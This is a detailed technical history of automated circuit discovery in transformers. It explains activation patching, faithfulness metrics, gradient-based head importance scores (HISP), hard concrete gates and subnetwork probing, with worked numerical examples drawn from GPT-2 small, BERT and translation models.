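# History of automated circuit discovery, from attention-head pruning to edge attribution

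## Transformers as graphs, and what it means to find a circuit

Automated circuit discovery uses algorithms to search for the small part of a neural network that produces a given behaviour. It is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts whose function a person can describe. Researchers first looked for these parts by hand, running many experiments on a single model. They later used algorithms to automate the most laborious stage of that work. Several of these algorithms derive from pruning, an older practice of deleting parts of a network to make it smaller or faster.

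Most of this work is on transformers, the architecture of today's large language models, and much of it is on a single model, GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) describes it as the model that circuit researchers study most.

### The model as a graph

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. An attention head moves information between positions. At each token, it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, and uses them to bring in a transformed mixture of their vectors. An MLP block is a small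 feed-forward network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logits determine each token's probability of coming next.

No head or block overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their analysis on this fact: at any depth, the residual stream is simply the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers, and the heads within a layer contribute separate terms of their own. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the same thing as an equation:

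y_i = f_i(y_0 + y_1 + … + y_(i−1))

Here y_0 is the token vector, f_i is the computation that component i performs, and y_i is its output. The sum that reaches the tenth layer therefore still includes the output of a second-layer head as a separate term. A later component may add something that cancels this output, but no component in between has to pass it on.

That sum lets researchers draw a transformer as a graph. Each head or MLP block is a node, and each term in a node's input is an edge from the earlier component that produced it. Each node's output appears in every later sum, so it has an edge to every later node, however many layers apart they are. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they have no edges between them.

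The number of edges depends on how a head's inputs are counted. A head uses its input to form a query and a key, which together determine where it attends, and a value, which is the content it moves. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) gives the query, key and value separate incoming edges. A head in the second layer then has 14 possible sources (the token vector, the 12 heads of the first layer and its MLP block) and 42 incoming edges. GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, has 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the final output. The total is 32,491, which matches the figure from Hanna and colleagues. With a single input per head, it would be 11,611. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, and Bhaskar and colleagues report 3.88 million for the 13-billion-parameter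 model CodeLlama-13B.

A circuit is a subgraph of these nodes and edges that is meant to account for the model's behaviour on some task. Testing whether it does requires experiments.

### The indirect-object sentence

The example that recurs throughout this literature is a sentence with its last word missing:

"When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to"

The natural continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced this task and named it indirect object identification. Choosing the name that appears only once solves it. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The task is a convenient test because a small model performs it reliably and a person can state the rule in one line, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*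 (2026) still includes it.

The usual measure of performance here is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues found an average of 3.56. A logit difference of 4.0 means the model gives "Mary" about 55 times the probability of "John", because the ratio of the two probabilities is e raised to the logit difference.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure more than the alternatives because it ignores anything that raises both names equally, such as a component that only indicates that a name should come next. It is also close to linear in the residual stream, so a component's effect on it is roughly the same whatever the other components contribute. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The measure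 can still mislead, because a change that damages the model indiscriminately may lower the wrong name's score and look like an improvement.

To find what produces the answer, researchers need a second sentence in which the behaviour is absent and almost everything else stays the same. The original is the clean input and the altered one is the corrupted input. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name:

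"When John and Mary went to the store, Sally gave a bottle of milk to"

Now neither John nor Mary occurs twice, so the prompt doesn't favor either name, and the logit difference falls to roughly zero. Alternatively, the prompt can have Mary give the milk, which makes "John" the correct answer.

The choice matters because comparing two inputs can only expose components that respond to the difference between them. Both sentences above should end with a name, so a component that predicts only that some name comes next will appear to have no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda list half a dozen corruptions of this task, some of which reveal where the model represents the names themselves and others where it represents their positions.

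### Removing a component and swapping its activation

Ablating a component means replacing its activation, the vector it outputs on a given input, to remove its contribution. The simplest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, and suggested that later components may rely on an earlier component's average value, so a zero disturbs them even when the earlier component carried nothing relevant. They instead used the component's mean activation over a set of similar sentences. This keeps information that is constant across those sentences, such as the fact that a head outputs a name, but removes information that varies, such as which name it outputs.

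Another option is to insert the component's value on the corrupted input. Each activation then has a value the network actually produces, but the combination of inserted values may still never occur in normal use.

Activation patching turns that last replacement into a measurement. It takes three runs of the model:

1. Run the clean sentence and note the logit difference, say 4.0.
2. Run the corrupted sentence and store every activation.
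3. Run the clean sentence again, overwrite one head's output with its stored value, and let everything downstream recompute.

If the logit difference is now 2.5, that head carried some of the information about who gave the milk. Researchers can do the same to a single edge by overwriting the head's term in one later node's sum while all other nodes still receive the clean value. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) defines an edge's importance as the size of the resulting change in the metric.

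The swap can also go the other way, from the clean run into the corrupted one, but Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not equivalent. Putting corrupted values into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while putting clean values into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. If the answer requires heads A and B together, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so both show up as important, but restoring either one alone achieves nothing. If either head is enough on its own, corrupting one at a time changes nothing, so both look useless. Something similar happens in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, where backup heads take over once the main ones are gone.

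### Scoring a circuit

Patching one component at a time identifies candidate components. A whole circuit is tested for faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task when everything else is ablated. Hanna and colleagues run the model on the clean sentence but rebuild the input to every node. Edges in the circuit contribute their values from the current run, and all other edges contribute values stored from the corrupted run. A circuit with every edge gives the ordinary clean run, while the empty circuit, which has no edges, is equivalent to running the corrupted sentence.

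Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, place a circuit between those two extremes:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is the logit difference. Suppose the full model scores 4.0, the empty circuit 0.0 and the circuit 3.4. Then f = (3.4 − 0.0) / (4.0 − 0.0) = 0.85, so the circuit recovers 85% of the behaviour. The loss looks larger in terms of probability, where the ratio of "Mary" to "John" falls from about 55 to about 30.

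The score depends on the corruption as well as on the circuit. If the corrupted sentence had Mary giving the milk, the empty circuit would favour "John" and might score −4.0. A circuit that reached 3.4 would then get f = 7.4 / 8.0 = 0.925. This makes faithfulness figures hard to compare between papers that use different corrupted inputs. Some papers also define faithfulness differently. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation and subtracted the circuit's score from the model's. For their hand-found circuit the difference was 0.46 out of 3.56, which means the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

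A higher f is not always better. Some heads make the right answer less likely, so a circuit that omits them can score above 1. Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers had been using one word for two aims: finding the parts that help performance, and finding all the parts that affect it, including those that harm it. For the second aim, f should be exactly 1, and a higher score counts as an error.

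### Why every method is a shortcut

Given a score, one could in principle try every subgraph and keep the smallest faithful one. Each of the 32,491 edges is either in or out, so there are 2^32,491 candidates, a number with 9,781 digits. Considering only whole heads reduces this to 2^144, or about 2 × 10^43.

A cleverer algorithm is unlikely to make exact search for the best circuit practical. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that many versions of the problem are NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time unless a central conjecture of computer science, P ≠ NP, is false. Many versions are hard even to approximate. The proofs concern worst cases in plain multilayer perceptrons, so a method may still do well on a particular trained transformer, though without a general guarantee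 of finding the best circuit.

One common shortcut is greedy removal. Its generic form, given in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026), starts with the whole model, goes through the components in some order, and deletes each one whose removal leaves the circuit faithful. This needs one test per component. Other methods estimate the importance of all edges at once from gradients, or let each edge take a value between 0 and 1 so that ordinary training can adjust it.

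A toy network from the same paper shows how greedy removal can miss a smaller circuit. It has two binary inputs, x1 and x2, and six components whose outputs it combines by exclusive-or, an operation under which two equal values cancel. The first component outputs x2, the second and third both output x1, and the fourth and fifth both output the exclusive-or of x1 and x2. The sixth always outputs 0. Everything cancels except x2, so the first component alone is a perfect circuit. The first three components together also compute x2, but removing any one of them gives wrong answers. Testing them one at a time would therefore make all three seem essential, although the second and third could be removed as a pair. The second and fourth components together also compute x2, and neither is part of the one-component circuit.

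A faithful circuit need not be the smallest one or the only one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran one discovery algorithm repeatedly on the same copying task in real language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The runs returned different sets of edges that performed the same function.

### Three choices, and the order of the methods

The methods in this history differ in which units they remove, what values they substitute, and what standard they judge the result by.

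Removing a head cuts all its outgoing edges at once, whereas removing an edge leaves the head's other connections intact. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that measured accuracy rose by as much as 85 percentage points when they kept every outgoing edge of the selected nodes instead of only the edges the algorithm had chosen.

The replacement may be zero, a mean or a corrupted activation. The standard may be the logit difference, the overlap with a circuit that people found earlier, or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the circuit's whole output distribution differs from the model's. Either choice can be changed without changing the search procedure. Conmy and colleagues had to rebuild two older algorithms to compare them with their own, inserting corrupted activations where the originals used zeros.

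The main methods, with some of the tools and tests they rely on, appeared in this order:

- May 2019: learned gates let training switch attention heads off.
- May 2019: the head importance score for pruning (HISP), from Michel, Levy and Neubig, ranks attention heads by a gradient score.
- 2020: activation patching comes into use on language models.
- 2021: subnetwork probing, from Cao, Sanh and Rush, learns a mask over a frozen model.
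- November 2022: path patching, from Wang and colleagues, traces direct connections between heads by hand.
- Early 2023: attribution patching, from Neel Nanda, estimates patching effects with gradients.
- April 2023: ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), from Conmy and colleagues, tests and removes edges one at a time.
- October 2023: edge attribution patching (EAP), from Syed and colleagues, applies that estimate to every edge at once.
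- March 2024: AtP*, from Kramár and colleagues, corrects some of the errors of attribution patching.
- March 2024: EAP-IG, from Hanna and colleagues, averages gradients along a path between the corrupted and the clean input.
- March 2024: sparse feature circuits, from Marks and colleagues, use learned features as nodes in place of heads.
- June 2024: Edge Pruning, from Bhaskar and colleagues, learns a mask over edges.
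- March 2025: circuit tracing follows features through a replacement model, a copy with more interpretable parts.
- April 2025: the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues tests methods on shared tasks and models.
- August 2025: relevance patching (RelP) changes the backward rule behind attribution scores.
- February 2026: the algorithms of Hadad and colleagues return circuits with proofs of faithfulness over continuous ranges of inputs.
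- April 2026: *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) applies gradient scoring and pruning to features.
- June 2026: *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order correction to attribution patching.

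## Ranking attention heads by gradient, 2019

The head importance score for pruning (HISP) estimates how much a model's loss, its error on a task, would change if a given attention head were removed. It scores all heads at once, without removing any. The score was introduced in 2019 and uses a calculation from thirty years earlier.

### Estimating a deletion without performing it

In 1989, Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* estimated how much each unit of a small neural network matters. Measuring directly how much the error rises when a unit is removed takes a full pass through the training data for every unit. *Skeletonization* instead multiplies each unit's output by a coefficient that stays at 1, where 0 would remove the unit, and calculates how fast the error would rise if the coefficient were lowered. If the error kept changing at that rate until the coefficient reached 0, the rate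 would equal the increase in error from removing the unit. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients for training, gives this rate for every unit at once.

In one test, a network had four inputs and needed only the first. Removing that input raised the error by 5.36, while the estimated increase was 0.46. For the other three inputs, both values were near zero. The estimate was much too low for the first input, but it was still highest for the input that mattered, which is enough for pruning. Mozer and Smolensky also wanted to understand networks, and they noted that the same coefficient could go on each connection instead of each unit.

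Le Cun, Denker and Solla applied similar reasoning to individual weights in *Optimal Brain Damage*, published the same year. They approximated the error with a Taylor series, which predicts a function's change from its derivatives at one point. Training ends near a minimum, where the first derivative is roughly zero, so they relied on the second. The predicted change in error from deleting a weight u is hu²/2, where h is the second derivative of the error with respect to u. They ignored interactions between weights, so the predicted change from deleting several was the sum of the individual changes. In a digit-recognition network with 2,578 parameters, the predictions held for about the first 800 deletions. After that the error rose faster than predicted, partly because of the ignored interactions. Hassibi and Stork included those interactions in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*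 (1992), and reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights.

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, went back to the first derivative. They pruned whole feature maps, the output channels of an image network, and scored each by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the loss. In a trained network, the first derivative averages close to zero across examples, but on single examples it can be strongly positive or negative. Averaging its absolute value measures its typical size.

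### The score, step by step

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, brought this method to transformers. They put a mask variable ξ_h on each head h, so that the attention output of a layer becomes

ξ_1 Att_1(x) + ξ_2 Att_2(x) + …

Here Att_h(x) is the output of head h on input x. A mask of 1 leaves the head as it was, and a mask of 0 replaces its output with zeros. The importance of the head is the average sensitivity of the loss L to its mask:

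I_h = E |∂L(x)/∂ξ_h|

E stands for the average over a dataset, and the derivative is taken with all masks at 1.

The mask affects the loss only through the product ξ_h Att_h(x). Raising ξ_h by a small amount ε adds ε Att_h(x) to the layer's output, and this changes the loss by ε times the dot product of the head's output with the loss gradient at that output. By the chain rule, then,

I_h = E |Att_h(x) · ∂L(x)/∂Att_h(x)|

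Nobody has to build the masks into the model, because ordinary backpropagation already yields both factors.

Suppose a head outputs (2, −1) on some input and the gradient there is (0.3, 0.5). The dot product is 2 × 0.3 + (−1) × 0.5 = 0.1, so turning the mask from 1 down to 0 should lower the loss by about 0.1, which means the head does slight harm on this input. On a second input the output is the same but the gradient is (0.2, 0.5). The dot product is now 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the head helps. The signed values average to zero, as they would for a head that never affects anything, but the absolute values average to 0.1. Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial for this reason.

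Because HISP uses the absolute value of the gradient, it can't distinguish heads that help from heads that harm. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) uses the absolute value to rank heads and the sign to separate supportive heads from harmful ones.

The approximation saves a great deal of computation, since HISP needs only one forward and one backward pass over the data. Measuring the effect of removing each head takes one forward pass per head, plus one for the intact model, as Michel (2020) points out in *Are sixteen heads really better than one?*, a blog post about the work. That is 145 passes for BERT, a widely used text-reading model with 144 heads, and 289 for a large translation model.

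Michel and colleagues then normalised the scores by layer, dividing each by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer. Scores of 3 and 4 become 0.6 and 0.8, and so do scores of 0.03 and 0.04 in another layer. They took this step from Molchanov and colleagues, who had compared their scores with the measured effect of removing each feature map in an image classifier. Across all layers, the rank correlation between score and effect was 0.14 for raw scores and 0.73 for normalised ones. However, a normalised score mostly compares a head with others in its own layer, so a layer whose heads all matter little can have much the same scores as one whose heads all matter a lot.

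Finally, they removed heads in order of score, starting with the lowest, 10% of the total at a time, and tested the model after each step. The method ranks the heads, and the user decides how many to remove. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, describe the procedure as recomputing the scores after every few removals. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) recomputes a related gradient score after each pruning step, on the grounds that a ranking made on the full model becomes outdated as heads are removed.

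### Experiments on translation and BERT

Michel and colleagues tested two trained models. The first translated English into French and had three kinds of attention: within the source sentence, within the translation so far, and from the translation back to the source. Each kind had 6 layers of 16 heads. They measured translation quality in BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations. The second model was BERT, which they had trained further on MultiNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither.

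Michel, Levy and Neubig began by removing one head at a time from a translation model. Of the 96 heads that attend within the source sentence, only 8 changed the BLEU score by a statistically significant amount when removed, and 4 of those removals raised it. The most damaging removal lowered the score by 0.53 points, from a baseline of 36.05.

Michel et al. (2019) then removed all but the best head from one layer at a time. This had little effect in most layers, but the translation model's score fell by 13.56 BLEU points when they did it to the last layer of attention from translation to source. In comments published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019), a reviewer objected that they had used the test set to pick each best head. When they repeated the experiment with heads chosen on separate data, the change in performance was not significant in any BERT layer, or in half of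 the translation model's layers.

Neither experiment removed heads from many layers together. When heads were pruned across layers in the order set by HISP, the translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% before performance fell noticeably, and beyond that it dropped sharply. The same reviewer considered these figures the paper's main result and found them much less surprising than the claim about single heads. BERT's limit also depended on the task, and it could lose up to 60% of its heads on a sentiment task.

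Removing half of BERT's heads made it 17.5% faster on batches of 16 or 64 inputs, but only 1.9% faster on single inputs. On MultiNLI, half was more than the 40% that could be removed without noticeably hurting performance.

Michel and colleagues repeated the single-head removals on a second dataset for each task to see whether the same heads mattered. For translation, for example, they used Reddit comments instead of news. The effects on the two datasets had a correlation above 0.5, which suggests that a head's importance carries over between kinds of text. Both datasets in each pair tested the same task, so the result is little evidence of whether a head matters for other tasks.

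### Why measured removals gave a worse ranking

Michel and colleagues also pruned both models in order of the measured effect of removing each head alone. Ordering heads by HISP, the gradient-based score, gave better results, even though HISP only approximates that effect. A second reviewer asked why, but Michel and colleagues did not address the question in their reply, which NeurIPS also published.

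Redundancy is one likely reason that a model can fail when heads are pruned by their individual importance. If two heads can each do the same job, removing either one alone does little harm, so both look useless and are pruned early. Redundant heads seem to be common. When Michel and colleagues pruned a smaller translation model at different stages of training, nearly all heads mattered about equally in the first two epochs (passes through the data). By the tenth, a large group of heads had become dispensable. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, found a possible mechanism in a simplified model of attention, where all heads first learn the same average signal and some specialise only later.

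A gradient can sometimes show that two heads matter even when removing either one alone leaves the loss unchanged. Suppose each head adds 1 to a total, and the loss is (total − 1.5)². With both heads, the total is 2 and the loss is 0.25. With one head, the total is 1 and the loss is still 0.25, so removing either head appears harmless. With neither, the loss rises to 2.25. The slope of the loss at a total of 2 is 1, so HISP gives both heads a score of 1 and keeps them. But if the loss were flat for any total above 1, the slope at 2 would be zero and HISP would miss both heads too.

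Redundancy is therefore probably only part of the explanation. The two rankings also differed in that HISP averages absolute changes in loss, while the removal ranking used the net change in BLEU or accuracy. If removing a head corrects 50 answers and spoils 50 others, accuracy stays the same and the head looks useless, although 100 answers depended on it. Molchanov and colleagues had isolated this factor in their image classifier by measuring every removal exactly, then pruning in order of net change in loss and, separately, in order of absolute change. Pruning by absolute change kept accuracy higher, even though pruning by net change began with feature maps whose removal reduced the loss. If Michel and colleagues recomputed their gradient scores during pruning, as Li and colleagues describe, that would also have helped, because removing one head of a redundant pair makes the other matter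 more.

The result shows that the exact effect of removing one head can be a poor guide to which heads can be removed together, not that gradients are better than measurements in general. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025), which still uses HISP as one part of a combined score, derives a bound on the rise in loss when several heads are removed at once. The loss rises by at most the sum of a first-order term, which is smallest for the heads with the lowest scores, and a quadratic term. HISP does not measure the quadratic term, which contains the interactions between heads. Researchers still use single removals. For example, *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) masks each head in turn and records the rise in loss.

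### What a high score means

Later work found better rankings. When Li and colleagues pruned BERT to 24 heads on MultiNLI, accuracy was below 50% with HISP and above 70% when they kept the model's weights fixed and learned the importance values by training. On a translation task with 24 heads left, HISP produced no meaningful output, while the learned values gave more than 20 BLEU. The 20% and 40% figures therefore show the limits of this pruning order more than how many heads the models need.

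Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, questioned whether it matters which heads are pruned. They removed half of BERT's heads at random, retrained the model, and lost less than 1% accuracy on average over four tasks. Retraining makes this possible because the remaining heads can adjust to take over the work of the removed ones. The result is useful for making a model smaller, but it doesn't help explain the original model, since the retrained one may compute its answers differently. Michel and colleagues did not retrain after pruning, which makes their scores more relevant to circuit discovery than most pruning results.

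Michel and colleagues were not looking for circuits. They scored whole heads, with no edges between them and no MLP blocks, so a high score doesn't show which later components use the head's output. They also had no corrupted input for comparison, so a head that tracks who gave the milk and a head that merely signals that a name comes next could both score highly, because zeroing either one hurts the prediction. They did not investigate what the important heads compute. Their method, HISP, becomes almost identical to attribution patching when corrupted activations replace the zeros, as in Conmy and colleagues' later comparison with ACDC.

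## Learned gates: from head pruning to subnetwork probing, 2019 to 2021

A HISP ranking scores heads with all of them in place, so it becomes outdated as pruning removes heads. Learned gates avoid this problem because gradient descent adjusts them all together. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a component's output, and a penalty pushes the gates towards 0 during training. If either of two heads is enough for a task, closing one gate reduces the penalty without raising the loss. Closing the other would then raise the loss, so it stays open.

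### Why training cannot count open gates directly

The goal is a model that still performs its task with as few components as possible, which suggests minimising

loss + λ × (number of gates that are not 0)

where λ is the price of an open gate. The count in brackets is the L0 norm. Gradient descent can't reduce it, because lowering a gate from 1 to 0.01 leaves the count unchanged, and only reaching exactly 0 lowers it. The slope is therefore zero everywhere except at the jump, where there is no slope at all.

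Penalising the sum of the gate values would provide a gradient, but it would also shrink the gates that should stay open. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, made the gates random instead. The expected number of open gates is then the sum of each gate's probability of being open, which changes smoothly. This solves the problem for the penalty but not for the loss, because the gradient can't pass through a gate that jumps between 0 and 1. Of the existing workarounds, one gave very noisy gradients, another gave biased ones, and a third, the concrete distribution, produced gates that could come close to 0 but never reach it.

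### The hard concrete distribution

Louizos and colleagues modified the concrete distribution so that its gates could close completely. Each gate has one learned parameter, its location, and a temperature β, which they fixed at 2/3. Producing a gate value takes four steps:

1. Sample a number u uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Squash it: s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + location) / β). The sigmoid function maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a low temperature pushes the results towards the two ends.
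3. Stretch the result to the range from −0.1 to 1.1: t = 1.2s − 0.1.
4. Clamp it to the range from 0 to 1: anything below 0 becomes exactly 0, and anything above 1 becomes exactly 1.

Suppose the location is 0. If u is 0.5, then s is 0.5 and the gate is half open. If u is 0.1, then s is about 0.036, the stretched value is −0.057, and the gate is exactly 0. If u is 0.9, the gate is exactly 1. The gate closes whenever s is at most 1/12, which happens when u is below about 0.17. It is therefore non-zero with a probability of about 0.83. In general,

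P(gate ≠ 0) = sigmoid(location − β log(0.1/1.1))

For a location of 0, this probability is sigmoid(2/3 × log 11) = sigmoid(1.60) = 0.83. A location of −3 gives 0.20, and a location of 3 gives 0.99. The sum of these probabilities over all gates replaces the count in the objective and has a nonzero slope at every location.

The loss now has a usable gradient too. All the randomness comes from u, so once u is fixed, the gate is an ordinary function of its location. The gradient is zero for draws that the clamp sets to 0 or 1, but other draws fall in between, so the location still gets a gradient on average. After training, Louizos and colleagues remove the noise and set each gate to 1.2 × sigmoid(location) − 0.1, clamped as before. Any location below about −2.4 then gives exactly 0. A location of 0 gives a gate of 0.5, so the parts divide cleanly into kept and deleted only if training moves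 the locations well away from 0.

### Gates on attention heads

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) put these gates on whole attention heads in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, which appeared in the same month as HISP. They studied translation models whose encoder, which reads the source sentence, had 6 layers with 8 heads each.

"Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention" (2019) ranked the heads by layer-wise relevance propagation before pruning any of them. This method distributes the logit of the model's top-ranked word backwards through the network. Each neuron divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, so two inputs that added 3 and 1 to a sum receive three quarters and one quarter. A head's relevance is the total share that reaches its neurons. In every layer, a few heads had much higher relevance than the rest. The technique was used again in 2025 to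 correct gradient-based patching.

Voita and colleagues then examined what the highly ranked heads attended to and identified three roles. A positional head gives its largest attention weight to the same neighbouring position, such as the previous word, at least 90% of the time. A syntactic head finds a word's grammatical partner at least 10% more accurately than a guess based on the most common distance between the two. In a model trained on subtitles, for instance, the best head attended from an object to its verb 84% of the time, against 46% for the guess. A single head in the first layer had the third role, attending to the rarest words in the sentence.

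To find out whether the remaining heads mattered, they added gates to the trained model and continued training it with the penalty. They kept the decoder, which writes the translation, fixed so that it couldn't take over the functions of pruned encoder heads. Varying λ changed how many heads remained. The gates became almost fully open or almost fully closed, leaving an ordinary transformer with fewer heads. On WMT, a standard English–Russian dataset, pruning 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the score by only 0.15 BLEU. On the simpler subtitle data, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model.

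These numbers are not directly comparable with the much smaller share of heads, 20%, that Michel and colleagues could remove from their translation model. The gates covered only the encoder, which has a third of the model's 144 heads, and the encoder's weights could adapt during pruning. When Voita and colleagues put gates on all three kinds of attention and trained the whole model, they reduced it to 58 heads on WMT, and the score fell from 29.6 to 29.36 BLEU. A model trained from scratch with the same 58 heads reached only 28.95. Extra heads therefore seem to help a model learn, even if it can later do without them.

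Pruning removed the specialised heads last. When 17 encoder heads remained in the subtitle model, they still covered every role that Voita and colleagues had identified. This agrees with the relevance ranking, but fine-tuning makes the result harder to interpret because it changes the model that the method is supposed to explain. As the number of heads fell, some roles moved to other heads, and positional heads began to track syntax as well. Voita and colleagues classified the surviving heads by what they did in the pruned model, so some may have acquired their roles during pruning. The experiment is good evidence that translation benefits from these functions, but weaker evidence about which heads performed them originally.

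The gates also made it hard to control how many heads remained. When Li and colleagues applied them to BERT, raising λ from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number of heads from 30 to 11. A higher λ sometimes left more heads, and no value, however small, kept more than 117 of the 144 heads. Their own method lets the user choose the number of heads directly.

### Techniques from model compression

Researchers who wanted smaller models worked on the same problem. Wang, Wohlwend and Lei (2019), in *Structured Pruning of Large Language Models*, split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces and put a hard concrete gate on every piece. They found that the same λ could produce very different model sizes after a slight change in the learning rate. Their remedy was an augmented Lagrangian, which replaces the fixed price with a penalty for missing a target size:

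λ₁ × (size − target) + λ₂ × (size − target)²

Training adjusts the two multipliers so that the penalty grows until the model reaches the target. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) still starts from the L0 penalty and this constraint.

In *Movement Pruning*, Sanh, Wolf and Rush (2020) gave every weight a score that changes during fine-tuning. At each step, the score changes by an amount proportional to −(gradient × weight), so it rises when training moves the weight away from zero and falls when the weight shrinks. This resembles the HISP score, except that movement pruning keeps the sign and sums the products over training. Sanh and colleagues showed that hard concrete gates on weights receive nearly the same update, with one extra factor. The full BERT scored 88.1 on a question-answering task. With 3% of its weights, it scored 54.5 when they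 kept the largest weights, 73.3 with hard concrete gates, and 79.9 with the best version of movement pruning.

### Masks over a frozen model

All of this compression work changed the weights along with the masks. To inspect a model as it is, researchers have to freeze its weights and train only the mask. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) did this for individual weights in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, using a relaxation other than the hard concrete distribution. They required mask values of exactly 0 or 1, because intermediate values could rescale the weights and give the network a function it didn't have before.

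In one experiment, they trained a network to do two separate additions, a + b and c + d, and then learned a mask for each. A mask shows only that the weights it selects are sufficient for a task, so they also inverted each mask, deleting just those weights, to test whether they were necessary. In a recurrent network, inverting the mask for a + b reduced accuracy on that sum from 100% to 2% but left c + d at 100%. The network had evidently learned addition twice, in separate weights.

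Freezing the weights doesn't guarantee that a mask reveals something the model already does. In *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020) used binary masks to teach BERT and two related models new tasks, and matched ordinary fine-tuning over eleven tasks. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reported that a large image network with random, untrained weights contained a subnetwork as accurate as a smaller network trained in the usual way. Choosing which weights to delete is therefore a form of training, and with enough weights to choose from, it can create an ability the model didn't have.

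Sparse masks can also be misleading. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020), which learns masks over a model's input, gives the example of a model that must tell whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest input that preserves the answer can return a single 8, which doesn't explain how the model took the other digits into account when it processed the full sequence.

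### Subnetwork probing

*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) used hard concrete masks to study which properties of language BERT learns in pre-training. The usual approach, probing, trains a small classifier to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's internal vectors. But a classifier powerful enough to find complicated patterns may also be able to learn the task itself. Subnetwork probing instead deletes parts of the model and tests whether the remainder can do the task.

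Its inputs are a frozen model and a set of labelled examples. Cao and colleagues attached a simple output layer for each task and trained it together with the mask, while BERT's own weights stayed fixed. Their objective is

average task loss + λ × R

where R is the average probability that a gate is non-zero, computed with the formula above. At each training step, they sampled one set of gates, multiplied the weights by it, and used the gradient to update the gate locations and the output layer. The output is a subnetwork, together with its accuracy on the task.

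They could attach a gate to each weight, each neuron or each whole matrix, and used neurons by default. Unlike earlier work, they changed λ during training. It stayed at 0 for the first quarter, rose steadily over the next half, and stayed at its maximum for the last quarter. With 30 passes through the data, the gates therefore had seven and a half passes to adjust to the task before the penalty began.

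### The control with reset models

Since a mask can find a working subnetwork even among random weights, high accuracy alone proves little. Cao and colleagues therefore ran the same procedure on two copies of BERT. In one, they reset the encoder to random values but kept the embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words. In the other, they reset both. A good probe should score high on the original model and low on the randomized copies. For comparison, they trained a conventional probe, an MLP with one hidden layer.

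| Task and probe | Pre-trained BERT | Encoder reset | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, subnetwork | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Part of speech, MLP | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Dependency parsing, subnetwork | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Dependency parsing, MLP | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Named entities, subnetwork | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| Named entities, MLP | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |

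On the pre-trained model, the subnetwork probe did better in every comparison, most clearly on dependency parsing (identifying the grammatical links between words), where it scored 86.86 against 76.65.

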